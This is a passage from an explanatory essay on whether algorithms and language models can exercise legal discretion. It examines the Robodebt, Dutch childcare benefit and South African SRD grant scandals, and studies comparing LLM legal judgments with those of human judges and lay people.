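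The next premise is that a language model will answer a hard question, and must make the underlying choices to do so. The Third Amendment restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes. Coan and Surden asked two models whether it prevented the governor of Colorado from staying in someone's house without permission. The models gave opposite answers because one took the word "soldier" literally and the other didn't. Both answers were coherent and persuasive, so a judge who had read only one might not have noticed that there was a choice to make.

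Coan and Surden say the model's choice depends on the user's wording, the model's training and design, and random variation. To illustrate the effect of wording, they asked GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus whether, under the law at the start of June 2022, all bans on elective abortion before a fetus is viable were unconstitutional. Both answered yes when the prompt named no method of interpretation and when it asked for a liberal approach. Both answered no when told to follow the original public meaning of the Constitution. They answered yes again when a longer description of that same method stressed that the original meaning is often unclear and allowed other considerations to fill the gaps.

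This was a small demonstration with models from 2024, and Coan and Surden presented it as one. A model that answers as an originalist when told to is only following instructions. It is more worrying that both models reversed their answers whenever the researchers gave them standard counterarguments. Newer models may hold their positions better, but something would still have to determine what those positions are.

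The last premise is that the decision to use a model at all, and the choice of which one, also need a justification based on values. A court might choose a model because it is cheap or because it follows precedent closely, and both reasons involve value judgments.

The argument does refute the hope that a machine could apply standards without values. But "conservation" is slightly misleading, because a system's unavoidable choices of value can be made without anyone exercising judgment, and Coan and Surden themselves call the comparison with physics rough. For two years, Colorado's website sent people who needed emergency help with their benefits to a telephone line with nine options, none of which covered food stamps or Medicaid. The choice of options settled a question of value, but quite possibly nobody ever considered whether those callers should get help, whereas Lipsky's overworked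 official at least spoke to the person affected.

Someone could accept every premise and still object that moving judgment can make it less arbitrary. A single threshold would have treated Montana's drivers alike, whichever officer stopped them. Coan and Surden can accept this, since they say the choice between people and models is always comparative, but their argument cannot establish where judgment is better exercised. Consistency also removes only one kind of arbitrariness. Colorado's program could apply the invented income limit to every cancer patient, and the limit would still have no basis in law.

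### The rule against fettering discretion

Some legal systems limit how far an authority can decide in advance how it will use its discretion. In the United Kingdom, an authority fetters its discretion if it applies a fixed rule where the law requires it to consider individual cases. It may have a policy but must remain willing to depart from it. Suppose a statute allows a council to make emergency payments to people in need, and the council's program refuses everyone with savings above £1,000. A woman with £1,100 in savings who has just lost her home to a fire could object that nobody considered her case, even if the threshold is sensible for most people.

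Ferrari Zumbini, in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* (2026), explains how this old rule applies to software. British authorities may generally automate discretionary decisions unless a specific rule or other legal duty prevents it, but a court may find that an overly rigid algorithm unlawfully fetters their discretion. A 2007 Australian government guide, which Citron cites, similarly warned that encoded rules must not "restrict or fetter" powers granted by legislation or policy.

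Germany avoids the problem by allowing fully automated administrative decisions only where the authority has no discretion and no assessment to make. The rule is clear, but it assumes that officials can recognise such cases in advance. Even the 90-day limit on staying with a relative, which seems to leave nothing to assess, requires judgment when someone has to count two separate stays. Italy accepts algorithms in discretionary decisions if people can understand and challenge the criteria and an official can correct the result. Ferrari Zumbini describes the outcome as dual discretion, in which the authority exercises discretion when it sets the software's criteria and an official exercises it again when checking the individual result.

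The British rule protects only powers that the legislature meant to leave open. It would do little for the woman in Citron's example, because the statute already entitles her to count as homeless and her complaint is that the program got the law wrong. The rule also does not determine who should set the threshold, so a council that hears exceptions properly may still have let its software supplier decide the ordinary cases.

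### What central choices offer

The strongest argument for moving discretion into a system's design is that people can see the choices, everyone gets the same treatment, and one correction can help everybody.

Ferrari Zumbini gives the example of a town that hires a company to plan its bus routes with software. The software can be set to favour short journeys, low costs or wide coverage, and a better network overall may require moving somebody's stop 900 metres. Planners working by hand would face the same conflicts but might never state how they had weighed them, whereas someone using the software must give each aim a weight. If town officials ask for several plans based on different weights, they can choose one and defend their choice. If they ask for only one plan, the technician has made the choice for them, perhaps without realising it.

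The law also affects whether the public can see such choices. Colorado did not publish the code of its benefits system, and Texas refused to release its system's data model. But in September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court gave the non-profit Civio access to the source code of a program that decides who qualifies for a social subsidy. Code that the public can read is in some ways easier to examine than the habits of hundreds of welfare workers.

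*Digital Discretion* (Busch and Henriksen, 2018) reviews 44 studies of technology and street-level work and suggests that moving discretion into computers can strengthen ethical and democratic values while weakening professional and relational ones. A program makes decisions more uniform because it cannot favour a claimant for being charming, which is a clear improvement, but unless a designer has provided for it, the program will also miss that someone who answers every question correctly is plainly ill.

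Software's greatest advantage is in correcting mistakes. As Citron observed, once experts have found and fixed a mistake, every later decision benefits at almost no extra cost, whereas a court that corrects one official does not retrain the others. But this advantage depends on people finding and fixing the mistakes, and Colorado was slow at both. Twenty years after the launch, The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that the system involved more than 30 vendors, each responsible for repairing its own part. The state may soon have a stronger reason to hurry. According to Complete Colorado's *Taxpayers on the hook for Colorado’s food stamp error rate* (2026), from October 2027 it will have to pay a share of food stamp costs that depends partly on how accurately it handles claims.

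Which mistakes get fixed also depends on who notices them. Citron pointed out that officials would probably investigate a flight-screening program that let a terrorist board, but not one that stopped a four-year-old. Benefits systems can have a similar bias. When Colorado overpaid food stamps by more than ten million dollars, the federal government noticed and sued. Someone the program wrongly turns away may get only a letter saying "Eligibility Denied" and have no reason to suspect that the rule was wrong.

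## What happened when welfare agencies automated legal tests?

Colorado's program contained hundreds of mistakes, and nobody could work out afterwards how much harm each had done. Three other welfare scandals are easier to analyze, because courts and official inquiries in Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa have examined what the law required, what the computers did and what officials knew. Critics of automation cite these cases as warnings. Its defenders reply that the computers did what they were programmed to do, and blame harsh laws or bad managers. Depending on who is right, the remedy may be to fix the software, change the law or make officials follow it.

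### Robodebt

Under Australian social security law, many benefits are calculated fortnightly. People report what they earned in the past two weeks, and their payment falls as their earnings rise. This short period suits people with irregular work, because they can claim in a bad fortnight without their earnings in better fortnights reducing the payment. Parliament has amended the legislation more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

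Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, that checked these reports against tax records. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the steps. The system spread a person's employment income for the year evenly over the fortnights and compared this average with what the person had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who could not provide one received a demand for repayment.

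Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13. Her tax record correctly shows A$19,500 for the year, which averages A$750 a fortnight. She claims benefits only while out of work and truthfully reports earning nothing. To see how this becomes a debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150.

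| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,500 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$750 | A$750 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$200 | A$200 |

On the averaged figures, she should have received only A$200 in each of the thirteen fortnights without work, so the department asks for A$300 back for each one, or A$3,900 in total, though she legally owes nothing. The errors don't cancel out over the year because the scheme flagged only fortnights in which the average exceeded the reported figure. Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earned A$750 every fortnight, but it goes wrong for people with irregular work, whom parliament had spent decades trying to encourage.

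The legal test here was a rule that took only arithmetic to apply. The human value in it was the lawmakers' choice of the fortnight as the unit, and the scheme disregarded that choice by dividing annual income by 26.

Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to a royal commission finding quoted in the legal magazine LSJ. Robodebt cut back human investigation of the discrepancies and left recipients to prove that they did not owe the money. Because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, they might need payslips from a job they had left years earlier.

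People who appealed could get a human reviewer, and the reviewers often did their job. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected averaging as a basis for a debt in numerous decisions, as the federal judge Beach (2026) noted in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* when approving a settlement with the victims. A tribunal ruling could cancel one person's debt but did not change the program, and the government kept averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had a better chance of stopping the whole scheme, but concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

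The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These totals overstate how much people did not owe, because some people's debts were the same size or larger when the department recalculated them lawfully. But the totals also leave out other kinds of harm. Beach wrote that there were many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. The government paid A$112 million under a first settlement in 2021, and the settlement Beach approved in June 2026 totals A$548.5 million.

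Passages of the royal commission's report that Beach quotes describe how the value was lost even though the statute protected it and the programmers understood their instructions. In late 2014, lawyers inside the Department of Social Services advised that the legislation required the use of actual fortnightly income. In February 2015, ministers received a document saying that the scheme would need a change in the law. By 3 March, the proposal for the cabinet no longer mentioned averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. Only two of the 57 recommendations made by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) directly concern the regulation of automated decisions. These two call for a clear path to review, published business rules and algorithms, and a body to audit such systems. Many of the others deal with legal advice, cabinet papers, the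 Ombudsman and the training of officials.

Defenders of automation have the stronger argument about Robodebt, up to a point. Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, also got income wrong in other ways. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that Centrelink must recalculate more than A$4 billion of debts, some of them decades old, because of a separate unlawful method called income apportionment. But averaging income by hand had taken an official's time and, usually, the recipient's consent, and both probably helped to keep it rare. Automation removed these checks, and Centrelink used averaging, a doubtful shortcut, to pursue hundreds of thousands of people.

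### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch childcare benefit law was itself severe, at least as officials and judges read it. The state refunds part of what parents spend on childcare. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the amount after the end of the year. Under the general act on income-related benefits, a parent who had received too much had to repay the full overpayment. For years the tax authority and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, also held that parents had no right to any benefit if they could not prove they had paid the full cost of childcare, including their own share.

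Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the state refunds 75% of it, and the parent must pay the remaining €3,000. The parent can prove payment of only €2,500. Under the all-or-nothing reading, the parent must return the entire €9,000. Under a proportionate reading, the state would refund 75% of the €11,500 the parent can account for, or €8,625, and the parent would return only €375.

In October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading and told the tax authority to take proportionality into account. The legislature had not changed the provisions, so they had always allowed a milder result, but neither the officials nor the judges had used it. Aristotle's equity would have been enough to spare the parent with the missing €500, but only if an official or judge had believed they had the power to apply it.

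None of this required a computer, but the tax authority also used a risk-scoring system to choose whom to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model, in use from 2013, that learned from past applications and gave new ones a risk score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, without being told why the model had scored them so highly. The model's indicators included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The right to the benefit depended on lawful residence, which officials could establish without sorting people into Dutch and non-Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority.

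The score made some parents more likely to face a check, but it did not decide whether anyone owed money. The all-or-nothing reading of the law made a check ruinous for anyone with a gap in their paperwork. If the parent in the example had owed €375 under the law, a biased selection would still have been discrimination, but it would not have cost the family €9,000. Random checks under the all-or-nothing reading would still have ruined families, though without regard to nationality. Much of the damage came from the combination of the two, which makes it hard to divide the blame between the law and the model.

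People also selected many of the victims without using the model. Anti-fraud teams investigated childcare agencies and stopped the benefits of the parents who used them, whether or not there was evidence against a particular parent. The best-known case, involving an agency in Eindhoven, affected roughly 300 families. One of the tax authority's legal advisers wrote in 2017 that it had acted wrongly there and should compensate the parents. Managers set the advice aside, much as their Australian counterparts had done.

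*Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that questioned those involved, criticised the tax authority and ministers. It also criticised the legislature for passing a law that could not do justice to individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding its harsh application for so long. The government estimated early on that about 26,000 parents had suffered, many with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and has since recognised more victims. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. A later parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), again criticised all three branches of the state.

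The affair suggests that having a human in the process is not a sufficient safeguard. Officials looked at the flagged applications, other officials handled the objections, and judges heard the appeals. All of them could see that a small gap in the receipts was producing an enormous debt, but most applied the interpretation of the law they had been given.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

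South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, when the pandemic had put many people out of work. The grant now pays R370 a month (about US$23) to working-age adults with "insufficient means". The regulations define this as not receiving "income or financial support", and set the threshold at R624 a month. The constitution gives people who cannot support themselves and their dependants a right of access to social assistance.

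"Income" has a settled core of meaning and a doubtful edge. Wages are income. It is less clear whether the word covers R700 that a sister sends once for a funeral, or money that a neighbour without a bank account asks somebody to hold. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) counts everything. Its automated check obtains the total amount received that month from the applicant's bank, which cannot show what the money was for. An applicant whose total is over the threshold does not get the grant.

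SASSA also searches government databases of taxpayers, student aid and unemployment insurance for signs of other support. Both sides in the later court case accepted that these databases are unreliable because the government does not keep them up to date. Someone who stopped receiving student aid a year ago may still appear as a recipient.

Unsuccessful applicants could appeal to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed, so human review formally existed. But the regulations barred applicants from submitting any evidence they had not provided with the original application, and the online form had no place for additional evidence. So the woman with the R700 could not show the tribunal a letter from her sister. The government conceded in court that this appeal was too narrow.

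In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled against the government in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Judge Twala declared that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular payments to which the recipient has a legal right, so a single gift is neither. He struck down the provisions for the bank and database checks, the requirement to apply online and the ban on new evidence. He accepted that a programme of this size needs safeguards against fraud, but rejected these ones because he found that their purpose was to save money by keeping out eligible people.

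The scale of the wrongful exclusion is uncertain. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million when new regulations came into force in April 2022, but the same regulations lowered the income threshold to R350, so the vetting cannot account for the whole fall. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people of eligible age were below the later R624 threshold, far more than have received the grant in recent years, but some of them never applied. The applicants cited a 2021 report in which a research unit suggested a false rejection rate of 35%, but the unit inferred this from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. According to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, the applicants' lawyer said when the case reached that court that errors might exclude as many as 33% of applicants, and that the tribunal refused 99% of about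 a million appeals a month. The 99% refusal rate is unlikely to mean that the first decisions were nearly always right, because the tribunal relied on the same kind of data and could not consider anything new.

The government's main defence of automation is practical. Its lawyer told the appeal judges that about 15 million people were on the system and that replacing the automated process with officials would bring "administrative paralysis", according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. If an official needed ten minutes per person, checking 15 million people every month would take nearly 16,000 full-time staff. That supports the government's argument, at least for a grant as small as R370. But spending ten minutes on each of a million appeals would take about 1,000 staff, which is expensive but does not sound like paralysis, and a better first check should reduce the number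 of appeals.

In *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights*, Kamolane-Kgadima and Matizirofa (2026) attribute the failure to automated verification without human review, which misses the context of informal livelihoods. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley argues more mildly that such systems are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. Both points apply to the bank check. Unlike in Robodebt, however, the regulations authorised the check, and the agency chose to count every deposit. It could have used a program to ask about the source of each payment, though this would have been slower.

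Some of the problems in Twala had nothing to do with software. The court also found the R624 threshold and the size of the grant unconstitutional because the government had let their value fall behind the cost of food. Flawless software would still have enforced that threshold. In a given month, between 10% and 15% of approved applicants were not getting their money, a failure that came after the vetting.

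The motive is still in dispute. The Treasury maintains that the checks are meant to prevent fraud and make sure only eligible people are paid. It also warned that a narrower meaning of "income" could add up to R60 billion a year to the cost. The applicants' lawyer replied that a government wanting fewer recipients should change the eligibility criteria openly. This seems right whatever the motive was, because Parliament and the public can argue about a published threshold, while few people would have known that a funeral gift counted as income until somebody lost the grant over it.

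The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. It had not ruled by 25 November, according to Damons (2026), in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028, and a permanent replacement is on hold until the court decides. SASSA still checks bank accounts every month. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, said in 2026 that the Treasury was pressing the agency to extend the same checks to grants for children, older people and people with disabilities. If that is correct, the checks could spread to those grants before the court decides whether they are legal.

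### What three failures cannot show

These three cases are well documented because they went badly wrong. Programs that pay the right people on time don't prompt royal commissions, so the three scandals can't show how often automation fails. Less visible failures may also be missing from the record, because people whom a program wrongly turns away, as Colorado's did, are less likely to suspect a mistake than people who receive a demand for money.

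The cases also don't provide a comparison with officials working without such systems. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), reports that in 2023 nearly half of the denials of food assistance in the United States involved an improper decision or inadequate notice. This casts doubt on the idea that careful individual judgment was the norm before automation, but it doesn't show that automated systems do better. The same article cites a Michigan system that accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment benefit fraud and was wrong 93% of the time. The two figures can't be compared, because they measure different errors in different programmes, and American food assistance offices also rely on software, as Colorado's did.

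The systems also used different technology. Robodebt divided annual income by 26, and the South African bank check compared a total with a threshold. Only the Dutch system was trained on past cases, and it selected people for review without deciding their claims. None of the systems used a language model, which could at least read the sister's letter about the funeral.

Ho and colleagues argue that due process requires agencies to measure whether people or machines pose the greater risk of wrongly depriving someone of a benefit. Six years into South Africa's programme, the parties are still arguing over an error rate inferred from the age of a database. SASSA could compare the two risks at modest cost by drawing a few thousand applications at random, having trained officials decide them with whatever evidence the applicants wished to offer, and checking the results against the automated decisions.

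## Do language models apply legal standards as judges do?

Unlike the programs behind those scandals, language models can try to weigh an excuse, so researchers have begun giving them cases that human judges had already decided in experiments. In the best-known comparisons, the models followed the law more closely than the judges did. Whether that makes them better judges depends on why the human judges departed from the law.

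### A war crimes appeal

In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal. The case was a real one from the international war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) explains. The researchers varied how sympathetically the file portrayed the defendant and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Of the two, only precedent should have affected the outcome, because the defendant's likeability had no bearing on the legal question.

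Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, as with the law students in the experiment. The professional judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked, and they concluded that it was a formalist.

The 31 judges were split across four versions of the case, about eight to each, so a few different decisions could have changed the result. The experiment also doesn't test how anyone applies a standard. A standard such as reasonable care makes some circumstances legally relevant, like the man bleeding to death in Hart's car. The war crimes defendant's appealing qualities were not legally relevant, and a model that disregards them might still give proper weight to the bleeding man.

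### A car accident between two states

*Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, directly compares a rule with a standard. It uses an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), which gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious lawsuit over a car accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The judges therefore had to decide which state's law applied, and the answer could determine whether damages were capped.

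Some judges sat in a hypothetical court in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. This is a rule, and the court only needs to know the accident's location to apply it. Others sat in a hypothetical court in South Dakota, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. This is a standard, and the court weighs where the injury occurred, where the parties live and other connections. If both parties come from the same state, that state's law usually applies. The researchers also varied which party was more sympathetic.

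*Silicon Formalism* reports that the judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, while GPT-5 reached it every time, under both the rule and the standard. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did. Klerman and Spamann reported that judges followed the law in about 77% of cases under the rule and fewer than 50% under the standard. This difference would be expected if rules constrain judges more, but Klerman and Spamann describe the evidence for this as weak at best in their published abstract.

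A perfect score under a standard is less impressive than it sounds, because researchers can score only cases whose right answer they already know. Some cases under a standard are clear, like Hart's extortionate price. If every competent lawyer would choose the parties' home state, the accident was a clear case too, and the model showed that it can reach the same conclusion as lawyers in such cases. It did not have to weigh competing connections in a case where lawyers disagree. *Silicon Formalism* defines an error as any departure from the law, but concedes that a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using the discretion the standard allows.

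The judges also worked under unusual conditions. They had no clerks to research a technical question that many of them rarely handle, and no court of appeal would read what they wrote. Klerman and Spamann suggest that appeals and public scrutiny may normally keep judges close to the law.

### Error or equity?

Posner and Saran defended the judges in their 2025 paper. In a passage quoted by US bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, they wrote that the judges' apparent weakness "is actually a strength", because judges can depart from rules that would produce bad moral, social or policy outcomes. They also argued that GPT-4o was probably the worse judge because it decided cases as students do, and few people think students judge better than professionals. According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner made the same point by asking "Would you want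 law students to be judges?" to an audience in April 2026.

The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students' lack of experience with witnesses, lawyers and the consequences of their decisions is a good reason not to make them judges, but they could still be better than judges at disregarding a defendant's charm. A judge who favours likeable defendants is harsher to awkward ones, and it would be odd to call that wisdom without another reason to think the likeable defendants deserved to win.

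The car accident offers somewhat better evidence of equity. An earlier version of Klerman and Spamann's study reported that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap. Aristotle tied equity to what the legislator would have said about the case, and a legislature that caps damages has accepted that some injured people will get less than they lost. A judge who awards full compensation only out of dislike for caps is therefore overruling the legislature. But a judge might reasonably doubt that the legislature had this case in mind. If a state caps damages to keep local insurance cheap, it gains little by applying the cap to two visitors from a neighboring state.

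Other results look more like ordinary mistakes. In a blog summary of the study posted by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann reported that judges who should have applied the modern standard tended to apply the old place-of-accident rule, which habit explains better than mercy does. They also found some bias towards plaintiffs but none towards the more sympathetic party. So sympathy appeared to influence judges in the smaller experiment but not in the larger one. The cases were very different, but the claim that judges temper the law with compassion needs stronger evidence than this.

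Real decisions suggest that both readings are partly right. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines about 22,000 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, on whether to release people accused of minor crimes without requiring a cash payment. For most magistrates, a short chain of yes-or-no questions, such as those about age and earlier warrants, predicted most decisions. The researchers read the records for a sample of the decisions that no such formula could predict. All of these came from errors in the data, charges outside the county, or details of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but the database did not contain. At least some of the unpredictable decisions were therefore responses to the accused person's particular circumstances.

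However, the magistrates did not all respond the same way. When Manchanda and colleagues matched similar cases, a magistrate gave the same result as in their own earlier cases 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. Some of the matched cases will have differed in ways the database missed, but that would have lowered both percentages. The gap between the two percentages suggests that a young person's chance of going home depended heavily on who was on duty, as outcomes did for drivers in Montana.

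### Too rigid or too free

A useful test would separate circumstances that a court may consider from those it should disregard. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attempted this in *JusticeAxis*, using 256 concluded criminal cases from 18 countries. Criminal courts usually have some freedom to adjust an outcome to the offender's culpability and the harm done, so circumstances that bear on either are legally relevant.

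For each case, law professors and practising lawyers wrote three judgments. One followed the court's actual decision. A rigid one applied the statute to the facts regardless of the circumstances. An ungrounded one relied on the story of the case and used legal grounds that the record did not support. The model received the evidence, the background and the relevant statutes and precedents, but not the charge or the outcome. It had to name the charge, choose an outcome and a sentence, and give reasons.

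The researchers then measured which of the three judgments the model's answer was closest to. The distance increases with differences in the type of outcome, such as prison instead of a fine, and in the length of the sentence. They compared lengths on a logarithmic scale, so the difference between one year and two counts for more than the difference between 19 and 20. They scored the direction of a model's misses by subtracting the number of ungrounded answers from the number of rigid ones and dividing by the total number of misses. The score ranges from −1, if every miss was ungrounded, to +1, if every miss was rigid.

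These are the results for the 128 evaluation cases, with the published percentages converted to numbers of cases. The last three models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the ungrounded judgment | Direction of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 | +0.17 |
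| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 | +0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 | +0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 | −0.30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 | −0.38 |

Tu and colleagues conclude that the typical failure changes with scale, from making unsupported arguments in the open-weight models to applying the statute's default outcome in the commercial ones. This fits the view of the strongest models as formalists, but the case counts support a weaker claim. The open-weight models gave rigid judgments at least as often as the commercial ones, and gave ungrounded judgments even more often. The better models seem to have reduced ungrounded answers more than rigid ones, and there is no sign that they became more rigid. The four commercial models missed only 53 times between them, and Gemini's misses were almost evenly split, with seven rigid and five ungrounded.

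The results also suggest that models can weigh circumstances. GPT-5.6 came closest to the court's decision in 120 of 128 cases, although the lawyers had written a rigid alternative for each one. A model can apparently disregard sympathy when it is legally irrelevant and still adjust an outcome when the law allows it.

One reason for caution is that a large model may have read about the cases in training, since their recordings were publicly released and some probably attracted news coverage. The researchers changed the names of those involved and withheld the outcomes, but a model might still recognise an unusual set of facts. Another reason is that the benchmark treats whatever the court did as the balanced answer. If the Texas magistrates had supplied the answers, a model could have been marked wrong for agreeing with one magistrate instead of another.

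### What ordinary people call reasonable

Under some standards, judges are supposed to look beyond their own views. In the 1990s, a Pepsi advertisement showed a teenager redeeming points for prizes, including a fighter jet for 7,000,000 points. A business student collected the points and asked for the jet. The court ruled that no reasonable person would have understood the advertisement as an offer. The judge may well have been right, but nobody had asked members of the public how they understood it, including the teenagers at whom it was aimed.

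In *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) investigated whether language models could predict what such people would think. A model normally carries nothing over from one session to the next, so a researcher can treat each session as a new participant in a randomised trial. The researcher might tell the model in some sessions that a safety precaution is common, and in others that it is rare. Comparing the answers shows how much that fact affects them, without asking the model to define "reasonable", which it could do by repeating a textbook. Arbel compared over 10,000 simulated judgments with those of hundreds of people in three areas of law.

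The negligence study contrasted two ideas of reasonable care, one based on costs and benefits and the other on what people commonly do. In the usual economic account, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. If a €100 railing removes a 1% chance of a €50,000 injury, the expected saving is €500, so the owner should install it even if no neighbour has one. Ordinary people give more weight to what others do than to this calculation, and the models did too. In the contract study, some models also reproduced the formalism of lay people, who tend to hold each other to the written terms, and could distinguish lay reasoning from that of professionals.

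The consent study is the most surprising. People think that a lie about the essence of a transaction undermines consent more than a lie about something else that mattered to the decision. For example, they think a man tricked into signing a lease he believes is a sale has consented less than a man who buys a car only because the seller lied about its mileage. *The Generative Reasonable Person*, a later version of Arbel's work, reports that the models showed the same pattern. The models are unlikely to have worked this out from a legal definition. They could have learned it from the published experiments that Arbel was replicating, but it seems at least as likely that they learned it from how people write about being deceived.

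Arbel also reports that models generally notice the same factors as people but often give them different weights. This limitation matters because Montana's speed law left the weighing open. A model that weighs the right factors wrongly will agree with people in easy cases but disagree in close ones, which are the cases that reach a court.

*Not ready for the bench* (2025), however, found only weak to moderate correlation between models' and people's judgments about whether legal language covers a set of facts, and changing the format of the question could reverse a model's answer. Models also disagree with each other about values. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* tested five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract to take a more profitable offer if they could fully compensate the other party. Many economists would say yes, while people who think a promise should bind would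 say no. When the user was not a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. These answers can't both be the view of the reasonable person, and different versions of the same model can disagree as well.

Even a perfect prediction of public opinion would not always settle what is reasonable. Arbel cites a 1932 American judgment about tugboats, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "strictly it is never its measure". If most tug owners sail without a radio that would warn them of storms, they would be judged reasonable by a survey of what is normal, but a court may still find them negligent because a whole industry can be careless.

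### What is a model's answer evidence of?

Some judges have consulted models about the meaning of words. In 2024, the US appeals court judge Kevin Newsom wrote about asking chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He saw the models as one tool among several for finding the ordinary meaning of a text. *Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) extends the idea to open-ended standards. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren argue that a model's tendency to reproduce majority views, which critics usually consider a bias, can be useful evidence of shared norms if courts examine it carefully.

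Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation*, object that such evidence has to pass two tests. First, the method must be reliable, giving the same result when somebody repeats it with trivial changes. When they re-examined the examples that supporters had published, small changes to the model, its settings or the prompt often altered the answer, sometimes enough to change who would win. Second, the method must measure what it is supposed to measure. A survey asking people to estimate the sun's surface temperature could produce very consistent answers, but it would measure what people think about the sun rather than how hot it is.

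Better models may pass the reliability test, and the perfect scores in the car accident case suggest that some already do on certain questions. Reliability would not help with the cereal problem, however. A model's answer about "landscaping" could reflect how homeowners use the word, how gardening companies advertise, or what the people who trained the model preferred. To find out, someone must compare the model's answers with those of the people whose understanding matters, as Arbel did for three questions. A court would need a similar comparison for the question before it.

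Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, grant for the sake of argument that a model can predict what ordinary people think. There is some evidence for this, including on Hart's example of a rule banning vehicles from a park. Models' answers correlated significantly with those of 2,800 English speakers who had said, in an earlier study, whether buses, bicycles, ambulances and other things are vehicles. Pruss and Allen argue that using these predictions would still not make a judge objective. Someone has to choose whether to ask the model what share of the public would call a pushchair a vehicle, or to measure how closely it associates the two words. Someone also has to decide whether the meaning of the word is what matters. A person who agrees that an ambulance is a vehicle may still be appalled at the idea of keeping it out of the park when someone there is having a heart attack.

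These choices involve values, which is close to Coan and Surden's argument that judgment moves instead of disappearing. Pruss and Allen add that public opinion has no democratic authority over a statute, since the people elected a legislature to write it and did not elect a sample of speakers to interpret it. This seems right for a statute's words but less convincing for a standard like reasonable care, which lawmakers often chose because they wanted courts to draw on the community's sense of how people should behave. A model's prediction, used as one piece of evidence of that sense, might be no worse than a judge's hunch if the judge still asks whether the community is right.

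### Right answers and right reasons

Grimmelmann and colleagues also distinguish the process of judging from the text it produces. People accept a written opinion partly because they take it as a sign that someone reached the conclusion by working through the materials. A language model can produce an equally persuasive opinion without doing that work, so a well-written opinion is no longer good evidence of careful reasoning. Grimmelmann and colleagues take no position on whether judging requires moral faculties, or on whether a computer could have them.

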